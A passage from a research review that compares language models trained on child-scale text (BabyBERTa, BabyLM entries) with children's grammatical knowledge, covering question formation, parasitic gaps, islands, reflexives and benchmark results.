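| main | first | did the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| **main** | **main** | **did the dog who has seen a boy try?** |
| main | neither | did the dog who has seen a boy did try? |

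The correct question, in bold, was the second-rarest choice for both kinds of network. The LSTMs chose either that question or the last one in the table, which is the mistake that children often make, 26% of the time, and the transformers did so 27% of the time. Picking at random would have given 33%.

The networks clearly failed, but they didn't quite follow the linear rule either. They favoured the second question, which has the first auxiliary at the front but leaves the relative clause intact. Each short stretch of it is good English, and the mistake appears only when one connects "has" with "try" at the far end. The question also contains the same auxiliary twice, and language models tend to give repeated words a high probability. The networks only scored finished questions and were never given the statements they came from, so they may have had no rule about moving auxiliaries at all.

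In a second, more direct test of the rule, Yedetore and colleagues took 10,870 yes/no questions from CHILDES, reconstructed the statement behind each one, and trained networks to produce the question after the statement. Some networks had first learned to predict words in the whole corpus, and others had no earlier training. On real questions they had not seen, the networks nearly always began with the right word. On sentences such as "a boy who is playing can try", they chose the first auxiliary more often than the main one. Earlier training on the whole corpus made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

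The transformers' choice also depended on which pair of auxiliaries was in the statement. For some pairs, they usually began the question with the first auxiliary. For others, they began with the same word wherever it stood, and for still others they used an auxiliary that was not in the statement. On average the transformers preferred the linear rule, but part of what they had learned was about particular words.

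Yedetore and colleagues conclude that a learner probably needs a hierarchical bias to learn the human rule from this input. They reason that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of text available, so if the transcripts contained clear evidence for the hierarchical rule, these networks should have learned it. They acknowledge that some other general-purpose learner might succeed, and that children can also use intonation, vision and meaning.

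### A hierarchical preference from child-directed speech

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, reached a more favourable result with even less speech. They used T5, a transformer with one part that reads an input and another that writes an output. They first trained it to restore hidden stretches of text in 5 million words of speech to children. They then trained it further, a step called fine-tuning, on 100,000 generated examples of sentence conversion, all of which fitted both rules. Finally, they tested it on statements with a relative clause in the subject and counted how often its output began with the main auxiliary. A model that followed the linear rule would score zero.

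The best model trained on speech to children scored 73%. The same network trained on about 10 million words of Wikipedia, with a similar number of sentences, scored 46%. Training on speech gave higher scores at all eight network sizes tested, ranging from 49% to 73%, compared with 7% to 48% for Wikipedia. With everything else equal, increasing the number of layers in each part of the speech-trained network from two to eight raised its score from 49% to 73%.

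Mueller and Linzen then increased the amount of written text to see when it would catch up with speech. Models trained on web text or Simple English Wikipedia needed 100 million words to pass 50%, and those trained on ordinary Wikipedia needed a billion. With ordinary Wikipedia, the score fell from 46% at 10 million words to 27% at 100 million. Adding the speech to 100 million words of web text did not help. On a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, models trained on nearly all the larger corpora scored almost perfectly, so speech has an advantage mainly on questions.

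Two choices favoured the speech. Mueller and Linzen chose the length of pretraining based on the speech-trained model's performance on the test tasks, and used the same length for Wikipedia. They also pretrained each network only once, so the error margins in their results reflect only variation in fine-tuning. These choices could explain some of the 27-point gap, but probably not a lead in all eight sizes.

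Mueller and Linzen's test differed from that of Yedetore and colleagues, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Mueller and Linzen gave their model 100,000 template-based examples of the task and tested it on sentences from the same kind of template, with the same vocabulary. Yedetore and colleagues gave their networks about a tenth as many examples, all from real conversations, and tested them on template sentences unlike those conversations. Even when both rules gave the same answer, these networks almost never got a complete template question right, which suggests that the sentences were unfamiliar in ways unrelated to the rule.

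The two works also use "bias" in different senses. Mueller and Linzen use it for anything that makes a model generalise one way rather than another, including earlier learning. Their 73% result shows that training on child-directed speech can make a network more likely to treat a new task hierarchically. It doesn't show that the network learned the rule for questions from that speech alone, as a child must. Still, if a learner can acquire a hierarchical preference from ordinary speech, the preference need not be innate.

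Their model is the most similar to BabyBERTa of those in this section. It was trained on the same 5 million words to predict masked text, and its vocabulary is the same size.

### When transformers arrive at the hierarchical rule

Some of the disagreement may come from what the networks are trained to do. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial data and varied only the training objective. In half of the 100,000 examples for questions, the model had to turn a statement into a question, and in the other half it had to copy a statement. Statements with a relative clause in the subject appeared only in the copying half, so the training data never included the matching questions.

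Models that learned to predict every word from the words before it chose the main auxiliary 76% of the time on average across five runs, and some runs reached 100%. Ahuja and colleagues compared this with four other objectives, such as producing only the question or filling in hidden auxiliaries. Models trained on those objectives did just as well on familiar sentence types but mostly failed on the new type, where the best of them reached 60%. Changing the size of the network didn't close the gap for questions.

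The poor result for filling in hidden auxiliaries is only a rough guide to how masked models like BabyBERTa would do. Of the objectives tested, it is the most like BabyBERTa's, but Ahuja and colleagues hid only the positions where an auxiliary could appear. When they hid words at random, as BabyBERTa's training does, the models did poorly even on familiar sentences.

The successful models were perfect on familiar sentences early in training but began to apply the hierarchical rule to new ones much later. Ahuja and colleagues looked inside one model partway through, when it chose the main auxiliary in only 30% of the new sentences. Switching off some of its attention heads left a smaller network that was right 100% of the time, while switching off others left one that always followed the linear rule. Both rules could still be found in the model at the end of training. When the researchers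 added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, the linear network never formed.

Their explanation for the preference is simplicity. It uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a grammar G given the data D is

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G),

where P(D | G) measures how well the grammar fits the data and P(G) is higher for simpler grammars. A linear rule looks simpler if the only job is to choose one auxiliary. A model that has to predict every word needs an account of the whole sentence, and one hierarchical grammar may then be simpler than a separate linear rule for each dependency. In most of their datasets, the hierarchical grammar had the higher probability and the models generalised hierarchically. In one case the linear grammar had the higher probability, and there the models failed. This is a correlation across a handful of artificial datasets, but it does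 predict the exception as well as the rule.

The objective can't fully explain these results, however. The networks of Yedetore and colleagues also predicted every word but failed, while Mueller and Linzen's mostly succeeded without doing so. Training time may also matter. Ahuja and colleagues went through their data 24 times, continuing long after the models had mastered it. Yedetore and colleagues' procedure for next-word prediction ends training soon after performance on held-out text stops improving, possibly before a hierarchical rule can emerge.

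### Parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement

Other rare constructions involve question words. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" (the filler) stands for the missing object of "with" (the gap). A gap is normally impossible inside certain parts of a sentence, called islands, such as the clause after "while" in some Zorro pairs. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021) found that language models predict a gap after a filler, but less strongly inside an island. They took this as evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for this part of grammar.

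Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) replied in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* with two cases in which the first gap is grammatical only because the sentence contains a second.

| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon |
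| Across-the-board movement | I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon | I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon |

In the parasitic-gap sentence, John is talking to somebody, and his talking will annoy that same person. The gap after "talking to" is inside a subject, which is an island, and is allowed only because "annoy" also has a gap. In the other construction, "and" joins two phrases, and a gap in one requires a gap in the other.

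Lan and colleagues compared the next word after "annoy". Their measure can be written as

Δ = log P(soon | opening) − log P(you | opening),

and a model passes if Δ is above zero. They built 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement, and tested seven models. Two were the CHILDES networks of Yedetore and colleagues, and the largest was GPT-3. GPT-3 passed 40.9% of the parasitic-gap items and 71.6% of the others. Without it, the best scores were 18.1% and 30.1%.

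Scores so far below 50% suggest that something other than the rule affects the results. "Annoy you" is much more common than "annoy soon", so Lan and colleagues added a more lenient test. They also measured Δ after an opening without a filler, "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy", where "you" is correct. A model passes if "who" shifts it towards "soon" at all, even if it still assigns "you" a higher probability. Nearly every model did better on this test, but only GPT-3 and another very large model did convincingly well, and both had learned from far more text than a person hears in a lifetime.

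Lan and colleagues tested whether the failures came from the networks or from the training text. They retrained one model, a transformer that had learned from 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, after adding 200 short sentences of the relevant kinds to its training text.

| Construction | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | Δ above zero | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gap | lenient | 14.4 | 65.5 |
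| Across-the-board movement | Δ above zero | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across-the-board movement | lenient | 56.7 | 97.2 |

Lan and colleagues tentatively conclude that the original text was too poor to teach these constructions, and that people who know them must bring something of their own. The improvement is large for so few added sentences. But those sentences began like the test sentences and used many of the same words, so the model may have learned a template more than a principle. They also retrained the model only once. They did not test children, so their results don't show at what age a child masters "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon."

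Some language models can handle these constructions. According to *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 was almost perfect on parasitic gaps in English and did well on them in Norwegian. The failures concern what a model can learn from a few million or tens of millions of words.

### PoSH-Bench

These works use different models, training text and scoring, so their results are hard to combine. Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench to test several constructions on the same models. Its 4,500 minimal pairs are made from words common in both child-oriented text and Wikipedia.

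| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | will the man who the boy did see leave? | did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands | who did he trust after seeing Jack? | who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | the boy said the girl likes herself | the boy said the girl likes himself |
| "Wanna" | when do you wanna laugh? | who do you wanna laugh? |

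The last pair depends on when "want to" can be shortened to "wanna". English speakers don't shorten it in questions like "who do you want to laugh?", where "who" is the subject of "laugh".

The training texts had 10, 30 and 50 million words, to cover the range of estimates for how much a child of about five has heard. Most of the text was transcribed speech, including film subtitles and talk between adults, and the rest was stories, books and Simple English Wikipedia. From one version of each text, Yang and colleagues removed the sentences that directly show the rule for questions or for binding. For each rule, they checked 1,000 of the remaining candidate sentences by hand and found no leftover examples for questions and six for binding. A model trained on this version has to rely on indirect evidence from other constructions that obey the same principles.

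The table shows results for GPT-2 models, averaged over three runs. Each construction's score is the mean of the published scores for its subtypes, and the overall score weights the four constructions equally.

| Construction | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | Wikipedia, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 75.8 |
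| Binding | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 61.7 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 51.4 |
| Overall | 63.6 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 61.9 |

Yang and colleagues read the overall scores as evidence that models can learn something about these rules without direct examples. The averages support this, but scores on questions stay close to chance at every size, and a five-gram model does slightly better on them. Leaving the direct examples in the training text changed the question scores by less than two points. Even with those examples and 100 million words of training text, the models scored only 51.9% on questions. In their review, Bazin and colleagues note that the poor performance on questions agrees with Yedetore and colleagues' result.

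The higher scores also may not show that the models learned the rule. One type of island pair contrasts "what did the girl see that he likes?" with "what did the girl see whether he likes?", and the models trained on 10 million words got 93.7% of these right. A model could do that by preferring "see that" to "see whether". On another type, "what did Ruth who helped the girl like?" against "what did Ruth who helped like the girl?", the models scored between 37% and 44%, which is below chance. Binding scores vary in a similar way. The models trained on 50 million words got 79.9% right on pairs like the one in the table, where matching the reflexive to the nearest noun gives the right answer. They were at chance on "the boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where "girl" is a distractor.

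Yang and colleagues conclude that child-oriented text works better than Wikipedia. At 50 million words, that lead comes entirely from results on "wanna", which is unlikely to appear in an encyclopedia. The Wikipedia models do better on questions at every size, even though Wikipedia contains hardly any questions. On Zorro, by contrast, models trained on Wikipedia did badly on questions. The Zorro questions mostly test basic word order, which appears constantly in speech to children. In PoSH-Bench, the model has to connect an auxiliary with a verb on the far side of a relative clause, and long written sentences may be better practice for that.

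### What might explain the failures

The tests may be unfair to small models, but that is unlikely to be the only reason why these models don't improve at all when their training data grows from 10 to 100 million words. Most of the tests need an auxiliary in both clauses, so they rely on odd phrases such as "the man who the boy did see". The children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment, by contrast, had natural prompts and somebody to ask. But the original GPT-2, which learned from billions of words, gets about 79% of the PoSH-Bench questions right, and GPT-5.4 gets at least 97% when asked to pick the grammatical sentence, so a model that knows enough English can solve the pairs.

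That flat line also counts against the simplest version of the "too little data" explanation. More text eventually helps, but not within the range a child hears. The text's content seems to matter more than its length. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, 200 well-chosen sentences had a large effect, and in Ahuja and colleagues' artificial data, making one example in eleven decisive was enough to rule out the linear rule. The decisive questions in PoSH-Bench's unfiltered text were far rarer, at 0.22% of sentences or less, and made no visible difference.

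Yedetore and colleagues favour the explanation that the models lack an inductive bias. Earlier work on artificial data gives this some support, since networks given each sentence's phrase structure as part of their input did generalise hierarchically. Yang and colleagues tried to supply a bias in three ways, using 10 million words of text. They trained a model on nested brackets before any English, steered its attention towards words close together in a parse of the sentence, or made it focus on recent words early in training, to imitate a young child's short memory. Steering attention by sentence structure gave the best results on BLiMP and Zorro, but the differences were much smaller on PoSH-Bench. There, the same method helped somewhat with questions and binding but not with islands, where combining brackets with short memory did better.

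A structural bias can therefore raise a model's average score on common grammar without giving it the rare rules. This is another reason not to infer from a Zorro score that a model has learned those rules. Adding a hierarchical bias also doesn't yet explain what children do. The biases tried so far may be the wrong ones, or the right ones in a form that networks can't use well.

The training objective and the length of training are harder to rule out as causes of the failure on questions, because nobody has varied them on realistic speech the way Ahuja and colleagues did on artificial data. Their models went through a long period of appearing to follow linear rules, and would have failed a test given during that time. The CHILDES and PoSH-Bench models were trained only until their predictions stopped improving. Until someone trains such models for much longer, their failure is good evidence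 that this way of learning from transcripts is inadequate, but only weak evidence that the transcripts lack the necessary information.

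## Comparing the model with a six-year-old

Psychologists mostly test whether a child understands a sentence by asking the child to act it out or match it to a picture. Zorro and BLiMP test whether a model scores a grammatical sentence higher than an ungrammatical one. A child can misunderstand a construction and still notice when somebody uses it ungrammatically, so a comparison between BabyBERTa and a six-year-old has to allow for the difference in method.

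### What children understand at five and six

English-speaking children produce their first complement clauses, such as "I know where Teddy is", between the ages of two and three, according to the earlier research reviewed in *The understanding of complex syntax in children from 5 to 9 years* (Frizelle, Oliveira-Buckley and colleagues, 2025). Adverbial clauses follow at around three. Those with "because" come first, at about two years and five months, and those with "before" and "after" appear about nine months later or more. Children also produce relative clauses before they turn three.

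Children's understanding of these sentences seems to lag behind their speech, even though children usually understand a construction before they use it. In older experiments, five-year-olds still misunderstood relative clauses, and schoolchildren had trouble with adverbial ones. Frizelle and colleagues attribute this partly to the tests. In many of them, a child has to choose among four pictures, which means remembering the sentence while ruling out three wrong answers. Many also use sentences unlike anything children say or hear.

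Their own test avoids both problems. Each child watches animations of about six seconds on a tablet, hears a sentence with each one, and touches a tick or a cross to show whether the two match, which they do in half of the items. A child has to get both the matching and the mismatching items right to show full understanding, because a child who understood only "the man took her dog" would still correctly accept "she knows the man took her dog" when it matched the animation.

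Frizelle and colleagues report results for 600 children in Ireland, aged from five to just under nine. Scores rose with age, and much of the growth came between five and a half and seven. The children did best on relative clauses ("he found the girl that was hiding"), less well on complement clauses ("she thinks the boy's hair is dry") and worst on adverbial clauses ("the boy played football before he watched TV"). Girls did better than boys, especially between six and seven, and children from disadvantaged areas scored lower until they were seven, so six-year-olds differ a good deal among themselves.

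Some of the difficulty has little to do with grammar. To reject "if the gate was open, the horse could walk away", a child has to notice that the horse is tied to a pole and reason about what would happen. The items with "thinks" require the child to understand that somebody can believe something false. A low score on these items may therefore underestimate a child's knowledge of syntax.

Children learn other constructions later still. In *The Acquisition of Syntax in Children from 5 to 10* (1969), Carol Chomsky showed children a blindfolded doll and asked whether it was easy or hard to see. Many of the younger ones said it was hard to see, as if the doll were doing the seeing. Many also treated "promise" like "tell", thinking that the person who received the promise had to act. Children also tend to learn passives of verbs like "see" later than passives of action verbs like "push".

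The common claim that grammar is nearly adult-like by six probably holds for basic word order, agreement and simple questions, which make up much of Zorro, but it is less accurate for sentences with several clauses. Bazin and colleagues justify using adult scores as a standard for models by citing evidence that children process syntax like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Frizelle and colleagues measured growth after that age, which suggests that this is too strong a claim for complex sentences.

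### The adult baseline

The 20 adults who checked BLiMP each judged 335 of its 67,000 pairs. Individually, they chose the intended sentence about 89% of the time. The majority chose it for 96.4% of the pairs, or all but about 12 of the 335.

Adults' mistakes on BLiMP must be concentrated in certain pairs, because a majority of 20 people would almost never be wrong if each person had the same 11% risk of a mistake on every pair. Some of those pairs are probably poor test items, which makes it hard to say what "human level" means. Bazin and colleagues think 96% may be the more accurate baseline, but they count a model as performing well if it scores close to 90%. A model at 86% is three points below the individual average of 89% and ten below the majority's 96%.

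Very large models don't reach either figure. In the comparison by Wilcox and colleagues, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 84% on BLiMP and fully trained RoBERTa-base scored 87%. A small model that falls just short of the adult score may therefore be limited by the test as much as by its input.

The cleanest comparison would give children and models the same test items. DevBench, a set of picture-based tasks covering vocabulary, grammar and meaning, includes answers from both children and adults. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to evaluate models that learn from images as well as text. BabyBERTa can't be evaluated on DevBench because it processes only text.

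Giving Zorro to children would be easier. Two puppets could each say one sentence of a pair, and the child would pick the puppet whose sentence sounded right. A few pairs from each paradigm would be enough for a first comparison, although nonsensical sentences such as "the lie on the foot is flat" would need to be replaced with ones that make more sense.

### BabyBERTa's five weak areas

Huebner and colleagues report that BabyBERTa performed at chance on five kinds of Zorro pair: negative polarity items, the gender of reflexives, ellipsis, superlative quantifiers such as "at least", and adjunct islands. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues later measured 65% accuracy on the quantifiers and 56% on the islands, so "at chance" is only roughly right.

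BLiMP covers the same areas more broadly and includes scores for adults. The table lists the models' accuracy under masked scoring and the adults' individual accuracy. The last column is a judgement based on the research discussed below.

| BLiMP area | BabyBERTa, speech to children | BabyBERTa, speech, news and Wikipedia | RoBERTa-base, 10 million words | RoBERTa-base, 30 billion words | Adults | Would a six-year-old pass the Zorro pairs? |
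|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives (gender and number) | 70.3 | 74.3 | 88.6 | 97.3 | 97.5 | almost certainly |
| Ellipsis | 54.4 | 69.3 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 85.0 | probably |
| Negative polarity items | 53.9 | 60.2 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 88.1 | in questions, but perhaps not with "only" |
| Quantifiers | 61.3 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 69.8 | 86.6 | perhaps not |
| Islands | 53.0 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 80.7 | 84.9 | probably |

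The clearest shortfall is in the gender of reflexives. A six-year-old knows that "she will give himself the wire" is wrong. In experiments from 1990, Yu-Chin Chien and Kenneth Wexler found that children of about six nearly always connected a reflexive with the right person. BabyBERTa got 52% of the Zorro pairs that test reflexive gender right. It can't see who is a boy and who is a girl, but that hardly explains the errors when the sentence begins with "she". Text can also provide enough information to learn reflexives, since RoBERTa-base does well on BLiMP's reflexives after training on 10 million words of Wikipedia and books.

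In the ellipsis pairs, the wrong version drops a noun but keeps its adjective, as in "allen got one brain and chris got two roman". Children leave out nouns long before school, in sentences like "I want two", but are unlikely to hear anyone keep the adjective like this. A six-year-old would probably notice the mistake, unless the odd subject matter was distracting. The same network scored 74.6% on BLiMP's ellipsis pairs after training on Wikipedia, so BabyBERTa can learn more about ellipsis than it did from speech to children. It may have learned so little from the transcripts because it processes each sentence alone, and in conversation the missing noun is often in the previous speaker's turn.

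Zorro tests the negative polarity item "ever" in two ways. The pairs with questions should be easy for a six-year-old, because the ungrammatical version ("william would ever keep the movie?") also has the wrong word order. The other pairs are harder for children. Their ungrammatical versions replace "only" with "even" in sentences like "only his rabbit will ever be in her magic". Stephen Crain and colleagues found in the 1990s that many preschoolers took "only the cat is holding a flag" to mean that the cat was holding only a flag. A child who is unsure what "only" applies to may also not know that it permits "ever".

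BabyBERTa's failure on superlative quantifiers is the least convincing evidence of a gap between the model and a six-year-old. In Zorro, a model should reject "no bird could catch at least six plants", but Julien Musolino reported in 2004 that preschoolers had trouble with "at least" and "at most" even in simple sentences. RoBERTa-base, trained on 30 billion words, also scores 17 points below adults on BLiMP's quantifiers, so a child-sized corpus can hardly be the main reason BabyBERTa fails.

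Adjunct islands are different, because children seem to respect them early. In 1992, Helen Goodluck and colleagues published experiments in which young children heard stories and then answered questions like "who did the elephant ask before helping?". The children generally named the one the elephant asked, not the one it helped. So, like adults, they didn't connect "who" to the clause after "before". BabyBERTa does little better than chance on such constructions, and more varied training text doesn't help. RoBERTa-base is also at chance on BLiMP's islands after training on 10 million words.

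BabyBERTa seems to lack at least three things that most six-year-olds have: the gender of reflexives, noun ellipsis and adjunct islands. On "at least" and on "ever" with "only", a six-year-old might not do much better than the model. These comparisons are tentative because none of the experiments with children used Zorro's sentences, and a child who knows a rule might still make mistakes when the sentences are nonsense.

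BabyBERTa has also had fewer words than a six-year-old, and a model with a child's full share of language might do better.

### How far later models have come

Most of the evidence on models trained on more input comes from the BabyLM Challenge. One track allows 10 million words of training text and another allows 100 million, which is more than a six-year-old is likely to have heard.

The table lists BLiMP scores for some of the best-known entries. Wilcox and colleagues report the scores for 2023, and Bazin and colleagues report those for later years.

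| Year | Model | Words | Passes through the text | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 10 million | over 2,000 | 80 |
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 100 million | over 450 | 85 |
| 2023 | BootBERT | 100 million | no limit | 86 |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 10 million | no limit | 81 (also given as 71) |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 100 million | no limit | 86 |
| 2025 | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 10 million | at most 10 | 71 |
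| 2025 | Simple Diffusion | 100 million | at most 10 | 77 |

BabyBERTa scored 61.6% on BLiMP, and models trained on 10 million words have scored up to 20 points higher. The best models trained on 100 million words come within three points of an individual adult and slightly exceed Llama 2. Wilcox and colleagues nevertheless write that "Human-level results have not been achieved yet".

The early results are less impressive as models of a child because the systems went through their training text so many times. ELC-BERT, which won both tracks in 2023, trained on more than 20 billion words in the smaller track and 45 billion in the larger, counting repetitions. When Wilcox and colleagues later retrained it with 20 passes, its scores dropped slightly, to the level of the other leading entries, so most of the benefit had come from the early passes.

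McGill-BERT, another leading entry in 2023, trained on single sentences instead of long blocks, as BabyBERTa had. It scored 84% on BLiMP with 100 million words and 75% with 10 million. Its developers think this approach particularly suits CHILDES transcripts, because one adult sentence often had little connection with the next once the organisers had removed the children's turns.

GPT-BERT, which combines masked and causal training, won the BabyLM Challenge in 2024. According to Charpentier and colleagues, more passes over the training data still improved scores that year, which favoured teams with more computing power. This was one reason the 2025 challenge limited training to ten passes.

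Under that limit, progress nearly stopped. The organisers retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline, and in the 100-million-word track its best version averaged 63.0 points across the language tasks, higher than any competition entry. The winning entry averaged 58.4. In the 10-million-word track, the winner beat the best baseline 58.3 to 57.3. On BLiMP, though, some models scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

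Across all three years, the reliable gains came from changes to the network or to the training task. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* also reports gains from careful preparation of the text and a thorough search for good settings. Entrants repeatedly arranged the training material from simple to complex, roughly as a child's input is, but this seldom helped much. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth competition for 2026, with a new multilingual track. According to Bazin and colleagues, the track covers English, Dutch and Chinese, and very little of the Dutch text is transcribed speech.

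### Checking the 2026 review

Bazin and colleagues reviewed this record in September 2026 and concluded that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human level on any test of syntax. That conclusion holds up, but several of their figures need correcting or explaining.

The paper gives GPT-BERT's BLiMP score with 10 million words of training data as 81% in the text and 71% in the table. Both may be correct scores from different training runs. The 2024 entry had no limit on passes through the data, while the organisers' 2025 baseline was limited to ten. If that explains the difference, the limit lowered the score by about ten points, and the lower score is better for comparison with children.

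They report the wrong Zorro scores for Padovani and colleagues' causal models. They list 61% for both the model trained on CHILDES and the one trained on Wikipedia, which are the BLiMP scores, and infer that the kind of text makes no difference. On Zorro, the models scored 76% and 69% respectively, and the whole difference came from questions.

A third discrepancy concerns the generalisation test on which Çağatan's best model did poorly. Researchers train a model on examples that fit two rules, one about structure ("is the main verb in the -ing form?") and one about surface word order ("does 'the' come before 'a'?"). They then test it on new examples to see which rule it learned. Scores run from −1, if the model always follows the surface rule, to 1, if it always follows the structural one.

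| ELC-BERT's training text | Bazin and colleagues | Wilcox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| 100 million words | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The winning model has almost no preference for structure according to the first set of figures, but according to the second its preference is at least as strong as that of Llama 2, which scored 0.26. Neither paper explains the difference. Wilcox and colleagues use their scores to argue that the best models' success on BLiMP could come from real linguistic generalisations, while Bazin and colleagues conclude that models systematically favour surface rules. Neither argument should carry much weight until somebody reconciles the figures.

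Wilcox and colleagues also found almost the same average scores on BLiMP paradigms that have featured in debates about the poverty of the stimulus, such as islands, and on all the others. But a paradigm that tests one of these constructions can still be solvable by a shortcut, so the similar scores don't show that models have learned the underlying syntax. Models trained on up to 100 million words score close to chance on pairs written to separate the hierarchical rule for forming questions from the linear one.

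### Do models process and learn language as children do?

A model could match a child's accuracy and still work quite differently, so some researchers compare which words or sentences are difficult for each and what each learns first.

Huang, Levy and Huang (2025), in *Surprisal and developmental sentence processing*, tested whether models trained on a realistic amount and kind of text could predict six established findings about how children process sentences. In some of these, children behave differently from adults. Their measure was surprisal,

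surprisal(w) = −log P(w | the words before it),

which is high when a word is unexpected. The assumption is that unexpected words take more effort to process.

The models correctly predicted four of the six findings. They failed on the other two, which depended on thematic roles (who does what to whom) and pragmatic knowledge (what a speaker is likely to intend). The successes suggest that exposure to word sequences can explain a good part of how children process sentences. The failures fit the idea that a learner trained only on text misses what children learn from watching events and interacting with people. But six findings are a small sample, and a model can more easily predict which sentences a child finds hard than acquire the child's grammar.

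The gap is larger in conversation. A paper that Charpentier and colleagues chose for an award tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of cooperative talk, for example by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

In *Language acquisition: do children and language models follow similar learning stages?* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 copies of GPT-2 and tested them throughout training, partly with items from BLiMP and Zorro. They compared the results with the speech of 54 children. The models acquired skills in a consistent order, and some but not all of the stages matched the children's. The models also learned the skills in parallel, improving on even the hardest ones from the beginning of training.

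That comparison is between a model's preferences and the sentences children produce. Even among children, the order in which structures seem to be learned depends on the task. Children start producing complement clauses very early, but Frizelle and colleagues found that they understand relative clauses best. A difference in this order between children and models may therefore come partly from the tests.

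The 2025 BabyLM Challenge compared the order in which models and children learn words. Entrants had to submit copies of their model from many points in training. For each word, the organisers tracked how surprisal fell over time, fitted an S-shaped curve and used it to estimate when the model learned the word. They then measured how well these estimates correlated with the ages at which children learn the same words. But the sentences used to measure surprisal came from web pages, where even a simple word may appear in contexts that no toddler would meet.

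Another task used invented verbs. Given "veed", people may choose "veeded", "ved" or "vode" as the past tense, and a model does well if its probabilities follow the pattern of people's choices. The models made no progress on this task for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to improve, but their scores on BLiMP, which tests how well a model recognises grammatical sentences, rose throughout training.

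The most accurate models were not always the most human-like. In the 10-million-word track, AMLM-Hard-Decay scored highest on language tasks but only 8.4 on the combined measure of human-likeness. MoEP scored highest on human-likeness, with 31.5, largely because of word learning, but scored five points lower than AMLM-Hard-Decay on the language tasks. In the other tracks, the two measures tended to rise together.

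### Explaining the gap

Unlike BabyBERTa, children hear speech, see their surroundings and interact with other people. Huebner and colleagues list intonation as one source of evidence the model lacks, and cite research in which toddlers used it to work out sentence structure. A pause or a change of pitch often marks the edge of a phrase.

Adding images has not helped so far. In 2023, models with access to other kinds of data generally did worse than those trained on text alone. In 2024, no entry with images beat the organisers' baselines, and the only such entry in 2025 scored 49.0 on language tasks, against 55.8 for the better baseline. These results are weak evidence of how much sight helps a child. Half the words in the organisers' corpus for the image track are captions for still pictures, and they replace half of the child-directed speech. A toddler hears speech while watching events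 unfold, such as somebody shouting at a dog as it runs away.

Attempts to add interaction have the same limitation. The best such system in 2025 used a Llama model to score a smaller model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. The smaller model averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, almost the same as the interactive baseline and well below GPT-BERT, which was trained on text alone. A creativity score is a poor substitute for a parent who answers a question or misunderstands a request. The lack of visual input and social interaction therefore remains a plausible explanation, especially for the failures on thematic roles and conversation. It is less plausible for the failure on "she will give himself the wire", because the sentence contains everything a learner needs.

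Repeated passes over the training text help the models, so repetition can't explain why they do worse than children, and the real gap is larger than it appears from the scores. A model that reaches 80% on BLiMP after reading the same 10 million words 2,000 times has learned much less from each sentence than a child does.

Weak or unsuitable biases are a stronger candidate. The successful BabyLM entries changed the learner more than the input, and some of these changes could plausibly favour grammar. For example, ELC-BERT's design keeps a word's identity separate from its position, which may make it easier to learn roles such as "subject". Another leading entry in 2023 cut its texts into chunks and recombined them 40 times, so the same phrase appeared in many contexts and the model could learn that it was a unit. But both systems combined several advantages, including much more training. When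 the number of passes through the data was equal, ELC-BERT's type of network was no better than the alternatives.

Bazin and colleagues offer another argument that models and children have different learning biases. They reason that if models learned as children do, a more realistic mixture of speech and writing should affect their scores, but it hardly does. Relying partly on the mistaken Zorro figures weakens this argument. The kind of text also matters considerably for particular constructions, such as questions and agreement, even where average scores are similar. It is also uncertain how much child-directed speech matters to children. Bazin and colleagues cite research on the Tsimane, a people of forager-farmers in Bolivia, whose children hear very little of it.

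Unsuitable tests probably explain part of the gap on BLiMP, where adults disagree with some answers and the largest models also fall short. Minimal pairs may even overstate a model's ability, since a person can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one next to it. Unsuitable tests are a poor explanation for the model's failures on questions with a relative clause in the subject, because large models solve those pairs and children manage similar questions by about five.
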